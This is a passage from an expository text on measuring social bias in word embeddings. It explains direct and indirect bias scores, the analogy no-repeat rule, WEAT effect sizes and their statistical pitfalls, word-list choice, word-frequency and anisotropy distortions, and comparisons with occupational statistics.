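Crowd workers are slow and cost money, so the July paper also defines two measures that need only the vectors. Direct bias is the average size of the gender component in a set N of words that ought to be neutral:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

Here |N| is the number of words, g is the principal component and c sets how strict the measure is. Suppose three words have cosines of 0.10, −0.05 and 0 with g. With c = 1 the direct bias is 0.05. With c = 0 any nonzero cosine counts as 1, so the result is 2/3. The researchers suggest c = 0 for uses such as college admissions, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable.

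With c = 1, this is the 0.08 average given earlier for occupation words. Bolukbasi and colleagues take it to mean that many occupations have a substantial gender component. But a random direction would give about 0.05 in 300 dimensions if the words pointed evenly in all directions, so the average occupation leans only modestly. The measure also ignores which way a word leans, so it cannot distinguish a vocabulary that follows stereotypes from one that reverses them.

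Indirect bias concerns two words that are both neutral by definition. Receptionists have no more to do with softball than with football, yet "receptionist" lies much closer to "softball". The likely reason is that both words lie on the female side. To estimate how much of a similarity comes from gender, the researchers remove the gender component from both words, scale what is left back to length one and see how far the similarity changes:

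β(w, v) = [w · v − (w⊥ · v⊥) / (‖w⊥‖ ‖v⊥‖)] / (w · v)

The symbol w⊥ stands for the vector w without its gender component. Suppose two invented words have a similarity of 0.20, and each has a component of 0.30 along g. Removing the gender components leaves 0.20 − 0.09 = 0.11, and rescaling divides this by 0.91, which gives 0.12. The similarity falls by 40%, so β is 0.40.

Projecting the occupations onto softball − football put these five furthest towards softball:

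| Occupation | Share of its similarity to "softball" due to gender |
|---|---|
| pitcher | −1% |
| bookkeeper | 20% |
| receptionist | 67% |
| registered nurse | 29% |
| waitress | 35% |

At the football end, gender accounted for 2% of the similarity between "football" and "footballer", 31% for "businessman" and 42% for "maestro". The measure therefore separates words that belong with their sports, such as "pitcher" and "footballer", from words that seem to be there mostly because of gender.

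Nobody knows the true share, as the researchers acknowledge, so these percentages cannot be checked against it. A large share can also be part of a small similarity, so gender could explain two thirds of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" even if the two words are not close. The measure counts only the part of each vector that lies along g, so it misses any gender association in the rest.

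### Race and religion

Both papers give race much less space. In June, Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that the nearest entry to "BLACK MALE" was "ASSAULTED", while the nearest to "WHITE MALE" was "ENTITLED TO". In July they projected the occupations onto the difference between "minorities" and "whites". The words nearest the "whites" end included parliamentarian, legislator and lawyer, and those at the "minorities" end were butler, footballer, socialite and crooner.

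The July paper calls this a strong racial stereotype, but gives no crowd ratings or correlation for it. The result also depends on one pair of words, and "minorities" is a political term as well as a word for people. The result is better read as a reason to investigate than as a measurement.

Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) extended the method to race and religion in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*. A single subtraction can't give a direction for three or more groups, so they took sets with one word for each group, subtracted each set's average from every word in it, and ran the principal component analysis on the results. For a set of two words, the results are half their difference and the negative of that, so the 2016 method is a special case.

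They trained word2vec five times on about 56 million sentences by American users of the discussion site Reddit. They scored the vectors by the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between group words, such as "church", "synagogue" and "mosque", and words that should have no link with any of the groups, such as "violent". A score of 1 means no similarity on average. The scores were 0.623 for gender, 0.892 for race and 0.859 for religion, and all three moved closer to 1 after debiasing.

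This score does not measure bias as a difference between groups, because it would fall below 1 even if "violent" were equally close to all three places of worship. Manzini and his co-authors acknowledge other limits. Their word lists come from American studies and are partly subjective. With several groups, the method can measure the size of a word's racial component but cannot show which group the word leans towards.

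Like the 2016 study, the paper uses analogies to illustrate the problem, including "black is to homeless as caucasian is to servicemen". The president of the ACL used examples from one version of the paper in the opening speech of the association's 2019 conference.

### The rule against repeating a word

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, objected to treating such analogies as proof of prejudice. Standard analogy software never returns a word from the question. Given "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", it cannot return "doctor", arguably the answer an unbiased embedding should give, and whatever it returns instead can look like prejudice.

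Mikolov's team mentioned the rule in 2013, and Linzen tested it in 2016. The July paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues describes it in an appendix, explaining that the word nearest to the result is often the one the question started from. But Nissim and colleagues believed that few people in the field, and fewer outside it, knew of the rule, and the responses to their first draft confirmed this.

They changed the software to allow repeats and put three well-known questions to the Google News vectors:

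| Question | Standard arithmetic, no repeats | Standard arithmetic, repeats allowed | 2016 pair formula, original settings | 2016 pair formula, restrictions lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to … | gynecologist | doctor | midwife | gynecologist |
| he is to doctor as she is to … | nurse | doctor | nurse | nurse |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to … | homemaker | computer programmer | no answer | schoolteacher |

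When repeats are allowed, the standard arithmetic always returns the job it was given. An alternative rule that multiplies similarities instead of adding them gives the same answers, with or without repeats.

The 2016 paper's title and its main analogy results come from two different methods. The title comes from the standard arithmetic with three words given. The 150 pairs that the crowd judged came from the generator. The title's pair could not have been among them, because the group kept only the 50,000 most frequent entries and "computer programmer" ranks 57,255th.

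Nissim and her co-authors grant that the generator involves less choice than a question about doctors, but its settings still affect the answer. They gave its formula "man", "woman" and "doctor". With a vocabulary of 50,000 entries, the answer was "doctors" at a threshold of 0.8, "nurse" at 0.9, "midwife" at 1 and "woman" at 1.2. With 100,000 entries, it was "gynecologist" at every threshold they tried. Researchers have no list of correct answers to help them choose a setting.

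The question is also ambiguous. Under the standard arithmetic, four of the ten best answers for "woman" were "gynecologist", "obstetrician", "ob_gyn" and "midwife", whose patients are women. These answers may reflect who goes to the doctor rather than who becomes one. People also choose which question to ask and which answer to publish. They usually ask which word is to "woman" as "doctor" is to "man", and seldom swap "man" and "woman", although the two questions give different answers.

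The first version of Manzini and colleagues' paper on race and religion accidentally reversed an analogy query. The title pairs "black" with "criminal" and "caucasian" with "police", but the query had paired "caucasian" with "criminal" and found "police" for "black". Manzini's group confirmed the mistake to Nissim and colleagues and replaced the examples in two later versions. Nissim's group tried to reproduce the final set with three different formulas. With each formula, four of the six reported answers could not reasonably be found among the ten best. Under the standard arithmetic, "servicemen" ranked about 212th on average, and "warzone", the supposed Muslim counterpart to the Christian "familial", ranked 7,172nd. The paper's distance scores for race and religion do not rely on these analogies.

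### Why the unrestricted answer is "doctor"

It is tempting to conclude that the vectors are fair after all, since they return "doctor" as soon as the software lets them. A little algebra shows why this does not follow. The search looks for the word with the highest dot product with doctor + (woman − man). For "doctor" itself, that is

1 + doctor · (woman − man)

and for any other word w it is

w · doctor + w · (woman − man)

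So w can win only if

w · (woman − man) − doctor · (woman − man) > 1 − w · doctor

The left side is how much further w leans towards "woman" than "doctor" does. The right side is how far w's similarity to "doctor" falls short of 1. A word with a similarity of 0.7 would have to score 0.3 higher than "doctor" on the gender scale. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, measured such scores for 48,088 common words with ten gender pairs and found a standard deviation of only 0.053. A gap of 0.3 is nearly six times that, so the analogy would almost certainly return "doctor" even if the vectors were heavily stereotyped.

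The famous "king" and "queen" example behaves the same way. With repeats allowed, "man is to king as woman is to what?" gives "king", but nobody concludes that the vectors ignore the difference between kings and queens. Allowing repeats also lowers the average accuracy of the standard arithmetic across categories of Google's analogy questions from 71% to 21%. The unrestricted search does return a new word when the vectors for the two things being compared are farther apart, as with "man" and "dog". In the preprint of their paper, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) report that "man is to doctor as dog is to what?" gives "veterinarian" even with repeats allowed.

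The restricted search has the opposite fault, since it must return a different word even when gender plays no part. "Man is to apple as woman is to what?" gives "apples". Zhang and colleagues tried the same kind of question on 550 pairs of words unrelated to gender, such as singulars and plurals. The program returned the other member of the pair 22% of the time overall, and 76% of the time for plurals. Because "man" and "woman" are so similar (their cosine is 0.77), subtracting one and adding the other changes little, and the search tends to return a near neighbour of the original word.

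Zhang and her co-authors conclude that "homemaker" appears because it resembles "computer programmer" (a cosine of 0.50), not because of gender bias. This goes further than their evidence. A cosine of 0.50 is high for two random words, but in a vocabulary of 3 million entries, some other word is very likely to be closer to "computer programmer". By the same algebra, "homemaker" can rank above a closer word only if it leans further towards "woman". Similarity probably made "homemaker" a candidate, and gender then helped it rank first. The analogy alone cannot show how much each contributed.

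### Findings that do not depend on the rule

The objection does not affect the occupation projections, which involve no search and no forbidden answers. "Homemaker" is the most female occupation on the 2016 list whether or not an analogy program may repeat a word. The correlations of 0.51 with crowd ratings and 0.81 with GloVe are also unaffected, as are the measures of direct and indirect bias. Nissim and colleagues do not dispute any of this. They state plainly that embeddings contain human biases and argue only that analogies are a bad way to find them.

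The 150 pairs fall somewhere in between. Even without a ban on repeats, the generator can never pair "doctor" with "doctor", because a word paired with itself has no difference to compare and scores zero. The pair "midwife" and "doctor" shows that "midwife" lies further towards "she" than "doctor" does, but not that "doctor" leans towards "he", because a neutral "doctor" could form the same pair. The crowd's votes are good evidence that people recognise many of the differences along the gender direction as stereotypes, but poor evidence about any single word.

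Projections have their own weakness, because their results depend on the word pair used. Zhang and colleagues scored 320 professions with each of the ten gender pairs from 2016, and only about a quarter leaned the same way with all ten. By one closely related measure, "surgeon" was male with she–he and female with woman–man. Even with she–he, the simple difference in similarity made "surgeon" male and "surgeons" female. Words near the middle change sides easily, but changing the pair also shifted a profession's score by more than one standard deviation 69% of the time.

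This makes the correlations across all the occupations more trustworthy than any one occupation's score. It also means 0.51 is a result for "she" and "he", which may be an unusually good pair. Zhang's group tested the pairs on personality traits, such as "assertive" and "compassionate", from a standard 1974 questionnaire about sex roles. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the vectors and the questionnaire was 0.35 for she–he but only 0.07 for woman–man.

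Using the principal component of all ten pairs makes the result depend less on a single choice, but it cannot capture associations that lie in other directions. When Kresin and colleagues removed the first component from word2vec, GloVe and FastText vectors, direct bias fell almost to zero, as its definition nearly guarantees. Scores on the Word Embedding Association Test, which uses no gender direction, changed more slowly and less consistently.

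## The association test: how it works and what distorts it

Caliskan and colleagues designed the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) to work without defining a gender direction. It compares lists of words by cosine similarity, so it also works for subjects such as insects or old age, which have no obvious equivalent of "she" and "he". The calculation is short, but some of its properties are easy to miss, and several things besides stereotypes can affect the score.

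### Four lists of words

Two of the lists hold target words, such as male names (X) and female names (Y). The other two hold attribute words, such as career words (A) and family words (B). Each target word w gets an association score, which is its average similarity to one attribute list minus its average similarity to the other:

s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

A name with an average similarity of 0.30 to the career words and 0.18 to the family words scores 0.12. The test statistic adds up the scores in each target list and takes the difference:

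S = Σ s(x) over X − Σ s(y) over Y

Suppose two male names score 0.12 and 0.08, and two female names score −0.06 and −0.10 (invented figures). The statistic is 0.20 − (−0.16) = 0.36.

To judge whether luck could produce such a figure, the test pools the target words, splits them into two equal lists in every possible way and recalculates the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of these regroupings whose statistic is larger than the real one. (Caliskan and her co-authors describe this in words as shuffling the attribute words, but their formula regroups the targets.) Four words allow only six regroupings:

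| Scores in the first list | Scores in the second list | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12, 0.08 | −0.06, −0.10 | 0.36 |
| 0.12, −0.06 | 0.08, −0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.12, −0.10 | 0.08, −0.06 | 0.00 |
| 0.08, −0.06 | 0.12, −0.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.08, −0.10 | 0.12, −0.06 | −0.08 |
| −0.06, −0.10 | 0.12, 0.08 | −0.36 |

None of the regroupings exceeds 0.36, so the formula gives a p-value of exactly zero. This overstates the evidence, because a grouping picked at random would be the real one a sixth of the time. Counting the real grouping as well gives a p-value of 0.17, the lowest possible with four words. Eight words per list allow 12,870 regroupings, and 25 per list allow about 126 trillion.

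The last number is the effect size, which is the difference between the average scores of the two target lists, divided by the standard deviation of all the target scores:

d = (mean of s(x) over X − mean of s(y) over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

In the example, the averages are 0.10 and −0.08, and the standard deviation is 0.092, so the effect size is 0.18/0.092, or 1.95. (This is the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of words. Dividing by one less than that gives an effect size of 1.69.)

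### What the effect size leaves out

If every score in the example were ten times smaller, the difference between the averages would be 0.018 and the standard deviation 0.0092, but the effect size would still be 1.95. A large effect size can therefore come from tiny differences in similarity, as long as the two lists' scores hardly overlap.

Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the effect size either. With 0.20 added, the four names score 0.32, 0.28, 0.14 and 0.10, so the female names are now also closer to career words than to family words. The effect size is still 1.95 because the test only compares one list of names with the other. Similarly, a test of names and pleasantness can give a positive result even when both groups of names are closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones.

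The effect size, d, also can't exceed 2 when the two lists are the same length. In that case, the variance of all the scores is the average variance within the lists plus the square of half the difference between the lists' average scores, so the standard deviation is at least half that difference.

By chance, d tends to fall further from zero when the word lists are shorter. Over all possible regroupings of the target words, it averages zero with a standard deviation of 2/√(2n − 1), where n is the number of words in each target list. The standard deviation is 2 with one word per list, 0.52 with eight and 0.25 with 32. Psychologists conventionally call an effect size of 0.8 large, but with eight words per list, random regrouping produces a d of at least 0.8 about 6% of the time.

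### Ten tests on GloVe and word2vec

Caliskan and colleagues took their word lists from published psychological studies, mostly Implicit Association Tests (IATs). They looked for studies of attitudes that are general in society and that used words rather than pictures. Their main results come from the GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, and they repeated the tests on the Google News vectors. These are the figures from the *Science* version, whose main effect sizes match those in the preprint:

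| Target words | Attribute words | People in the IAT | Effect size in people | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 26 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| The same groups, names from a résumé study | Pleasant, unpleasant (25 words each) | – | – | 1.50 | 1.24 |
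| The same résumé names | Pleasant, unpleasant (8 words each) | – | – | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 38,797 | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female terms | 28,108 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 91 | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 135 | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | about 43,000 | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

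A positive number means the first target list is associated with the first attribute list. With GloVe, all ten results have the expected sign and are statistically significant. The weakest, for mathematics and arts, has a p-value of 0.018.

The résumé names come from a field experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, published in 2004. They answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the applicant's name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. Nobody had run an IAT on these names, so the table has no human figure for them.

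Caliskan and her co-authors take the two WEAT results as further evidence that implicit bias helps explain what the employers did. The results show that the names have different associations in web text, but they are only indirect evidence about the employers because the vectors contain no information about the people who read those résumés.

In the preprint, Caliskan and colleagues wrote that every test they repeated with word2vec gave a significant result with a high effect size. They corrected this in the later version, noting that the test of young and old people's names found no significant effect. They still described the other nine effects as large, although 0.58 and 0.72 are only medium by the convention they cited. They attributed the weaker results to the size of the Google News text, which is about a tenth as long as the web text. Many of the names are rare in it, and rare words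 have noisy vectors.

### Why 1.81 is not two and a half times 0.72

Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the human column of the table with the others because, as they put it, the "subjects" in their experiments are words, not people. The effect size in an IAT is a difference in average reaction time divided by how much the reaction times vary, while in a WEAT it is a difference in average cosine divided by how much the cosines vary from word to word.

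The effect sizes for careers and families, 1.81 for the embedding and 0.72 for people, don't mean that the vectors are more biased than people are. An embedding resembles one pooled measurement of everybody who wrote the text. It contains no record of how much those writers differed, and nobody selected them to represent a population. The embedding's effect size also can't exceed 2, a limit that doesn't apply to the human figure.

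The two tests sometimes used different material. According to the preprint, people in the science study sorted a mixture of mathematics, science, art and language words, while the WEAT used only science and arts words. The effects in the two columns are still in the same direction.

### Tests with one word per list

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, argue that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Part of their case is that when each target list contains a single word, the effect size is always 2 or −2, whatever the words are, because the standard deviation is half the difference between the two words' scores.

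They show how easily a person could exploit this:

| Target words | Attribute words | Test statistic | Effect size | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door, curtain | masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2.0 | "Door" is more male |
| door, curtain | woman, man | 0.071 | 2.0 | "Door" is more female |
| dog, cat | masculine, feminine | 0.063 | 2.0 | "Dog" is more male |
| dog, cat | womanly, manly | 0.001 | 2.0 | "Dog" is more female |

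Ethayarajh and his co-authors call these associations highly statistically significant because the formula gives each a p-value of 0.0. The zero has the same cause as in the example with four names. Two target words allow only two groupings, and counting the real one gives a p-value of 0.5, which is not evidence of an association.

The example is a good reason never to run a WEAT on single words. It is less relevant to the ten published results, whose target lists all had at least six words. The opposite results for "door" are more troubling, because "masculine" and "man" are supposed to represent the same idea. Longer lists should average out some of this discrepancy, but they cannot remove it if the whole list is skewed in one direction.

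### Vector length and cosine

Ethayarajh and colleagues' other argument concerns cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. They define a word as unbiased towards two attribute words if it has the same association with each in the table that the embedding reproduces. In a perfectly fitted embedding, such a word has the same dot product with both attribute words. But common words tend to have longer vectors than rare ones, so equal dot products do not give equal cosines.

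For example, suppose a target word has length 2 and a dot product of 2 with each of two attribute words. The more common attribute word has length 5, and the rarer one has length 4. The cosines are 2/(2 × 5) = 0.20 and 2/(2 × 4) = 0.25, so the target word scores 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05 even though it is unbiased by their definition.

A WEAT removes some of this error by subtracting one target list's score from the other's. If the target words in both lists score −0.05 for this reason, the difference is zero. But if a word in the second list has a dot product of 4 with each attribute word, its cosines are 0.40 and 0.50 and it scores −0.10, which leaves a difference of 0.05. The error remains when one target list is closer than the other to both attribute lists.

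This proves that WEAT can report a bias where none exists. The proof doesn't establish that WEAT "systematically overestimates" bias for lists of ordinary length, because the same error can also hide a real association.

### Does training amplify a stereotype?

Ethayarajh and colleagues propose a replacement called the relational inner product association (RIPA). It is the dot product of a word's vector, at its full length, with a gender direction g of length one:

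RIPA(w) = w · g

The direction is again the first principal component of pairs such as "woman" and "man". What makes RIPA useful is that its value can be predicted from the text. When g comes from a single pair of words x and y, and skip-gram has fitted its table perfectly, RIPA is a multiple of

log [P(w | x) / P(w | y)]

where P(w | x) is the chance of finding w near x. A researcher can therefore calculate from word counts how gendered a word ought to be, and then measure how gendered its vector is. This bears on a question that the experiments with deleted *New York Times* articles left open, namely whether training strengthens the associations in the text or only copies them.

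Ethayarajh and his co-authors trained skip-gram on Wikipedia and compared the two values for three groups of words, averaging over ten gender pairs. These are the average sizes, regardless of direction:

| Group | Words | Predicted from the text | In the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered by definition ("queen", "dad") | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| Stereotyped ("nurse", "architect") | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 |
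| Other common words, chosen at random | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 |

Training amplified the gender association of stereotyped words, and amplified that of words gendered by definition even more. It did not make the random words any more gendered on average (p = 0.84). "Nurse" went from −0.190 to −1.047, where a minus sign means female. The pattern does not hold for every word. "Doctor" leaned slightly female in the text and less so in the vectors, while "architect" leaned female in the text and male in the vectors.

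They attribute the amplification to second-order similarity: words that share neighbours can end up closer together than their own co-occurrence would justify. "Nurse" shares many neighbours with female words, but there is no particular reason for a word such as "speed" to be close to words for either sex.

The choice of words probably exaggerates the contrast. The stereotyped words come from analogies that Bolukbasi's program found in the Google News vectors in 2016, and words chosen because they look gendered in one embedding are more likely to look gendered in another. The predictions also rely on estimates of two constants in the formula, although the close agreement for random words suggests that these estimates are close.

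RIPA has weaknesses too. Ethayarajh and colleagues expected the choice of gender pair to make little difference as long as all the pairs have roughly the same difference vector. Judging by Zhang and colleagues' results for professions, real pairs often don't. RIPA also has no significance test. Its inventors defend the omission by pointing out that an association is more likely to be spurious when it rests on few co-occurrences, and that the number of co-occurrences can't be determined from the vectors alone.

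### The choice of words

Every method in this field depends on a list of words that somebody chose. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 such lists from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias and examined where the lists came from. In seven of the papers, researchers reused lists from earlier work on bias, and in six they borrowed from the social sciences. Others extracted words from the text under study, picked them by hand, or paid crowd workers to suggest or check them. The researchers often did not explain their choice of words.

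Some lists contain the prejudice they are supposed to detect. A list for ugliness includes "fat", "overweight" and "wrinkled", and one for domestic work includes "mom". One pair of lists is meant to separate Black surnames from white ones, but "Harris" and "Robinson" appear on both.

Caliskan and colleagues' list of unpleasant words, taken from the 1998 IAT, contains "poverty", "jail", "divorce" and "cancer" alongside "stink" and "vomit". If African American names occur near "jail" and "poverty" in web text, this raises their unpleasantness score, whether the cause is hostility towards Black people or reporting about unequal incomes and imprisonment. The shorter list of eight unpleasant words has nothing about prison or income, and the résumé names still gave an effect size of 1.28 with it, so those words cannot explain the whole result.

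Antoniak and Mimno tested how much the choice of word list matters by taking six lists of female words from earlier papers and measuring how close each one lay to the average of a set of unpleasant words. They used vectors trained on two collections of Goodreads book reviews, 197,000 of romances and 136,000 of history and biography. The six lists gave similar results in the romance reviews but widely varying ones in the history and biography reviews, so a researcher comparing how harshly the two groups of reviewers wrote about women could get a different answer by choosing a different list.

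The six lists are not interchangeable. One consists of words such as "woman", "girl" and "she", another includes "nun", "heroine" and "businesswoman", and a third includes "nanny", "librarians" and "socialite", which are stereotypes about women rather than words for them. A careful researcher would reject the third list. Antoniak and Mimno found similar variation in the large Google News vectors, so the problem isn't confined to small collections.

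They also propose a simple check on a pair of lists. The researcher ranks the whole vocabulary along the direction the two lists define, then takes the difference between the lists' average ranks, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A high value means much of the vocabulary lies between the lists. The career and family words used in the WEAT score 0.933. A pair of gender lists with words such as "countrywoman" and "witches" on one side and "countryman" and "wizards" on the other scores only 0.375, and the overlapping surnames score 0.050. A researcher can run this check before measuring any bias, though it doesn't show whether the lists differ in the intended way.

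### Common words and rare words

Ethayarajh and colleagues thought that gender tests mostly avoid the problem of unequal word frequencies, because matched words such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most texts. Pronouns are an exception. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) reports 11.8 million uses of "he" in the English Wikipedia and only 3.5 million of "she". Words within the WEAT's female list also differ in frequency, with "her" about 650 times as common as "hers".

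Valentini and his co-authors isolated the effect of frequency by putting all the words of Wikipedia into random order. This keeps every word as common as before but removes any connection between a word and its neighbours. "Nurse" is then no more likely to occur near "she" than the frequencies of the two words imply, so a sound measure should show no stereotypes in the shuffled text.

They shuffled the text five times, trained skip-gram and GloVe on each version, and scored every word as the WEAT scores a target word, using the WEAT's lists of male and female terms. In both kinds of embedding, common words leaned male. For words that occurred about 10,000 times or more, this lean was large relative to the variation among words. In GloVe, rare words leaned female. A measure based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which uses only direct co-occurrence, did not clearly depend on frequency,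 although it leaned slightly male throughout.

Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) ran a companion experiment in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* that left the text in order but made "he" rarer. They randomly deleted sentences containing "he", reducing its count from about 12 million to 1 million, then 100,000, then 10,000. The remaining sentences were still a fair sample of how Wikipedia uses the word, and "she" kept more than 3 million occurrences.

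With GloVe, the scores changed so much that the gender association of some words reversed. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as female, and more strongly so than "hostess". "Lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler". This happens because GloVe tends to place common words closer to the more common of the two pronouns, and rare words closer to the rarer one. The distortion was smaller with skip-gram and mostly limited to very common target words. The researchers found similar results when they compared "African" with "European" and "rich" with "poor".

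These experiments scored individual words. A WEAT is partly protected because it subtracts the score of one target list from that of the other, so the effect of frequency should largely cancel out if both lists contain equally common words. Valentini and colleagues recommend that the attribute lists also have similar average frequencies. Where that is impossible, researchers can duplicate documents at random before training until the two lists are equally common.

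### Rare names and unpleasant words

The protection is most likely to fail for names. Caliskan and colleagues left out some African American names because they were too rare in the web text, then dropped the same number of European American names at random. This made the lists equal in length but did not match the remaining names for frequency.

Word frequency can distort the test because people use positive words more often than negative ones. If an embedding groups common words with common words, rare names will end up closer to unpleasant words even when nobody writes anything unpleasant about people with those names. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions* (2022), tested this on 1.12 billion American tweets from 214 metropolitan areas.

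Few areas had enough tweets for a good embedding of their own. The researchers therefore trained word2vec on about a million tweets drawn evenly from all the areas, and then continued the training separately for each area with 500,000 of its own tweets. They ran a WEAT on each set of vectors, with Caliskan's names and her pleasant and unpleasant words, and repeated the whole procedure five times to average out chance. Finally they compared each area's score with other information about it, including the average result of local people on the race IAT:

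| Measure for the area | Association with the WEAT score | After controlling for the frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (race IAT) | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 |

All five WEAT associations in the middle column are highly significant, and they stay significant after controlling for poverty, education, population and region. But three have the wrong sign. White people in areas with high WEAT scores expressed less racial resentment and less opposition to affirmative action than white people elsewhere, and the areas were less segregated.

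The last column explains this oddity. It controls for how often local tweets mention distinctively Black names compared with white ones, and none of the associations remains significant. Distinctively Black names are rare where few Black Americans live, and rarity alone raises the WEAT score. Van Loon and colleagues conclude that their WEAT was only a noisy measure of how rare the names were.

The conclusion is less secure for segregation than for the rest, because that association shrank by only about a third. The study also compares regions with one another, which is a different use of the WEAT from the original one. A critic can still attribute some of the effect size of 1.41 in web text to frequency rather than prejudice, though not necessarily all of it, and the original study had no control that would rule this out. The objection applies less to the result for male and female names,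 because neither career nor family words are unpleasant and all the names are familiar ones, such as John, Paul, Amy and Sarah.

### Unevenly spread vectors

Cosine similarity works best when vectors point in all directions about equally often, so that two unrelated words have a cosine near zero. In practice they crowd together. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, measured an average cosine of 0.059 between randomly chosen word2vec vectors and 0.192 between GloVe vectors. (Anisotropy is the technical term for this uneven spread.)

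They corrected for it with a standard statistical procedure called whitening, which moves the centre of all the vectors to zero and then rescales the space until the vectors vary equally in every direction:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here x is a word's vector, μ is the average vector, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. If the dimensions are independent, whitening divides each one by its standard deviation. Suppose the average is zero and the standard deviations are 3 and 1. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a cosine of 8/10, or 0.8, because both have a large value in the dimension that varies more. After whitening they become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine is 0.

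Ono and colleagues ran the ten WEATs on seven models before and after whitening. Five of the models are newer and give a word different vectors in different sentences, and in some of these the vectors are spread far more unevenly than in GloVe. After whitening, 12 of the 70 results lost statistical significance and 10 gained it, so the uneven spread can hide an association as well as inflate one.

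Four of the 20 results for word2vec and GloVe lost significance, and none gained it. The association of careers with male names barely changed, from 1.89 to 1.81 in word2vec and from 1.72 to 1.63 in GloVe. The main test of European and African American names lost significance in both, with the effect falling from 0.95 to 0.24 in GloVe. (These GloVe vectors come from a smaller set than Caliskan's, with 100 numbers per word, so the starting values differ from those in *Science*.) The effects in the two tests based on the résumé names shrank but remained significant.

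The other two results that lost significance were the word2vec results for mathematics and for science. They deserve less weight than the count suggests, because with eight words per list, an effect size must reach about 0.85 to be significant. The result for mathematics had been only 0.97, so a modest drop was enough to make it nonsignificant.

To check whether the whitened scores are more accurate, Ono and her co-authors compared the cosines with human ratings of how alike two words are. On the WordSim list, whitening raised GloVe's correlation with the ratings from 0.477 to 0.586 but lowered word2vec's from 0.686 to 0.661. Both improved on another list, SimLex. This is fair evidence that whitening makes cosines from these GloVe vectors more trustworthy, but weak evidence that it does so for word2vec, where three of the four losses occurred. The researchers estimated the correction from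 a single collection of Wikipedia articles and did not test whether another text would give the same results.

They warn that losing a result after whitening does not prove that a model is unbiased, and recommend that researchers publish both the original and whitened scores.

Across all seven models, 12 results lost significance, and eight of them came from the three tests of racial names. Ono and colleagues do not know why. One possible reason is word frequency, since Valentini and colleagues found that the two directions in which vectors vary most are closely tied to how common the words are. Whitening shrinks those directions, so it may be removing part of the effect that van Loon's group found in tweets. Repeating that study with whitened vectors would be one way to test this.

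## Whether the associations record society or misrepresent it

If "nurse" really does lie closer to female words than to male ones, the embedding may simply reflect that most nurses are women. Researchers have checked this by comparing embeddings with employment statistics, surveys and psychological tests. The embeddings match all of these to some degree, but they also contain associations that employment figures don't explain.

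### Women's share of an occupation

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues scored 50 occupations from American labour statistics for 2015, using a variant of the WEAT designed for facts. Each score is the occupation's average similarity to eight female words minus its average similarity to eight male words, divided by the standard deviation of all 16 similarities. In the GloVe vectors trained on web text, these scores correlated at 0.90 with women's share of each occupation. For 50 first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly, Jamie and Chris, the correlation with women's share of each name in the 1990 census was 0.84.

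The researchers chose words suited to an embedding. They shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and dropped occupations with no suitable single word. They also discarded the 20% of names whose vectors looked least like names, because some names, such as "Will", are also ordinary words. These steps are reasonable, but the correlations would probably be lower for a random selection of jobs and names.

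A high correlation also does not show whether the associations are the right size. Suppose women make up 10%, 50% and 90% of three occupations, and the occupations score −0.4, 0 and 0.4. The correlation is 1. It is still 1 if the scores are −1.6, 0 and 1.6, which exaggerate every difference fourfold, or −1.0, −0.6 and −0.2, which put all three occupations on the male side.

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues found a looser fit in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (2018). They compared each occupation's distance from the average of a list of female words with its distance from the average of a list of male words. In the Google News vectors, women's share of an occupation in 2015 accounted for 50% of the variation in this measure, whereas a correlation of 0.90 corresponds to 81%. The two studies used different vectors, occupations and formulas, so the gap has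 no single obvious cause.

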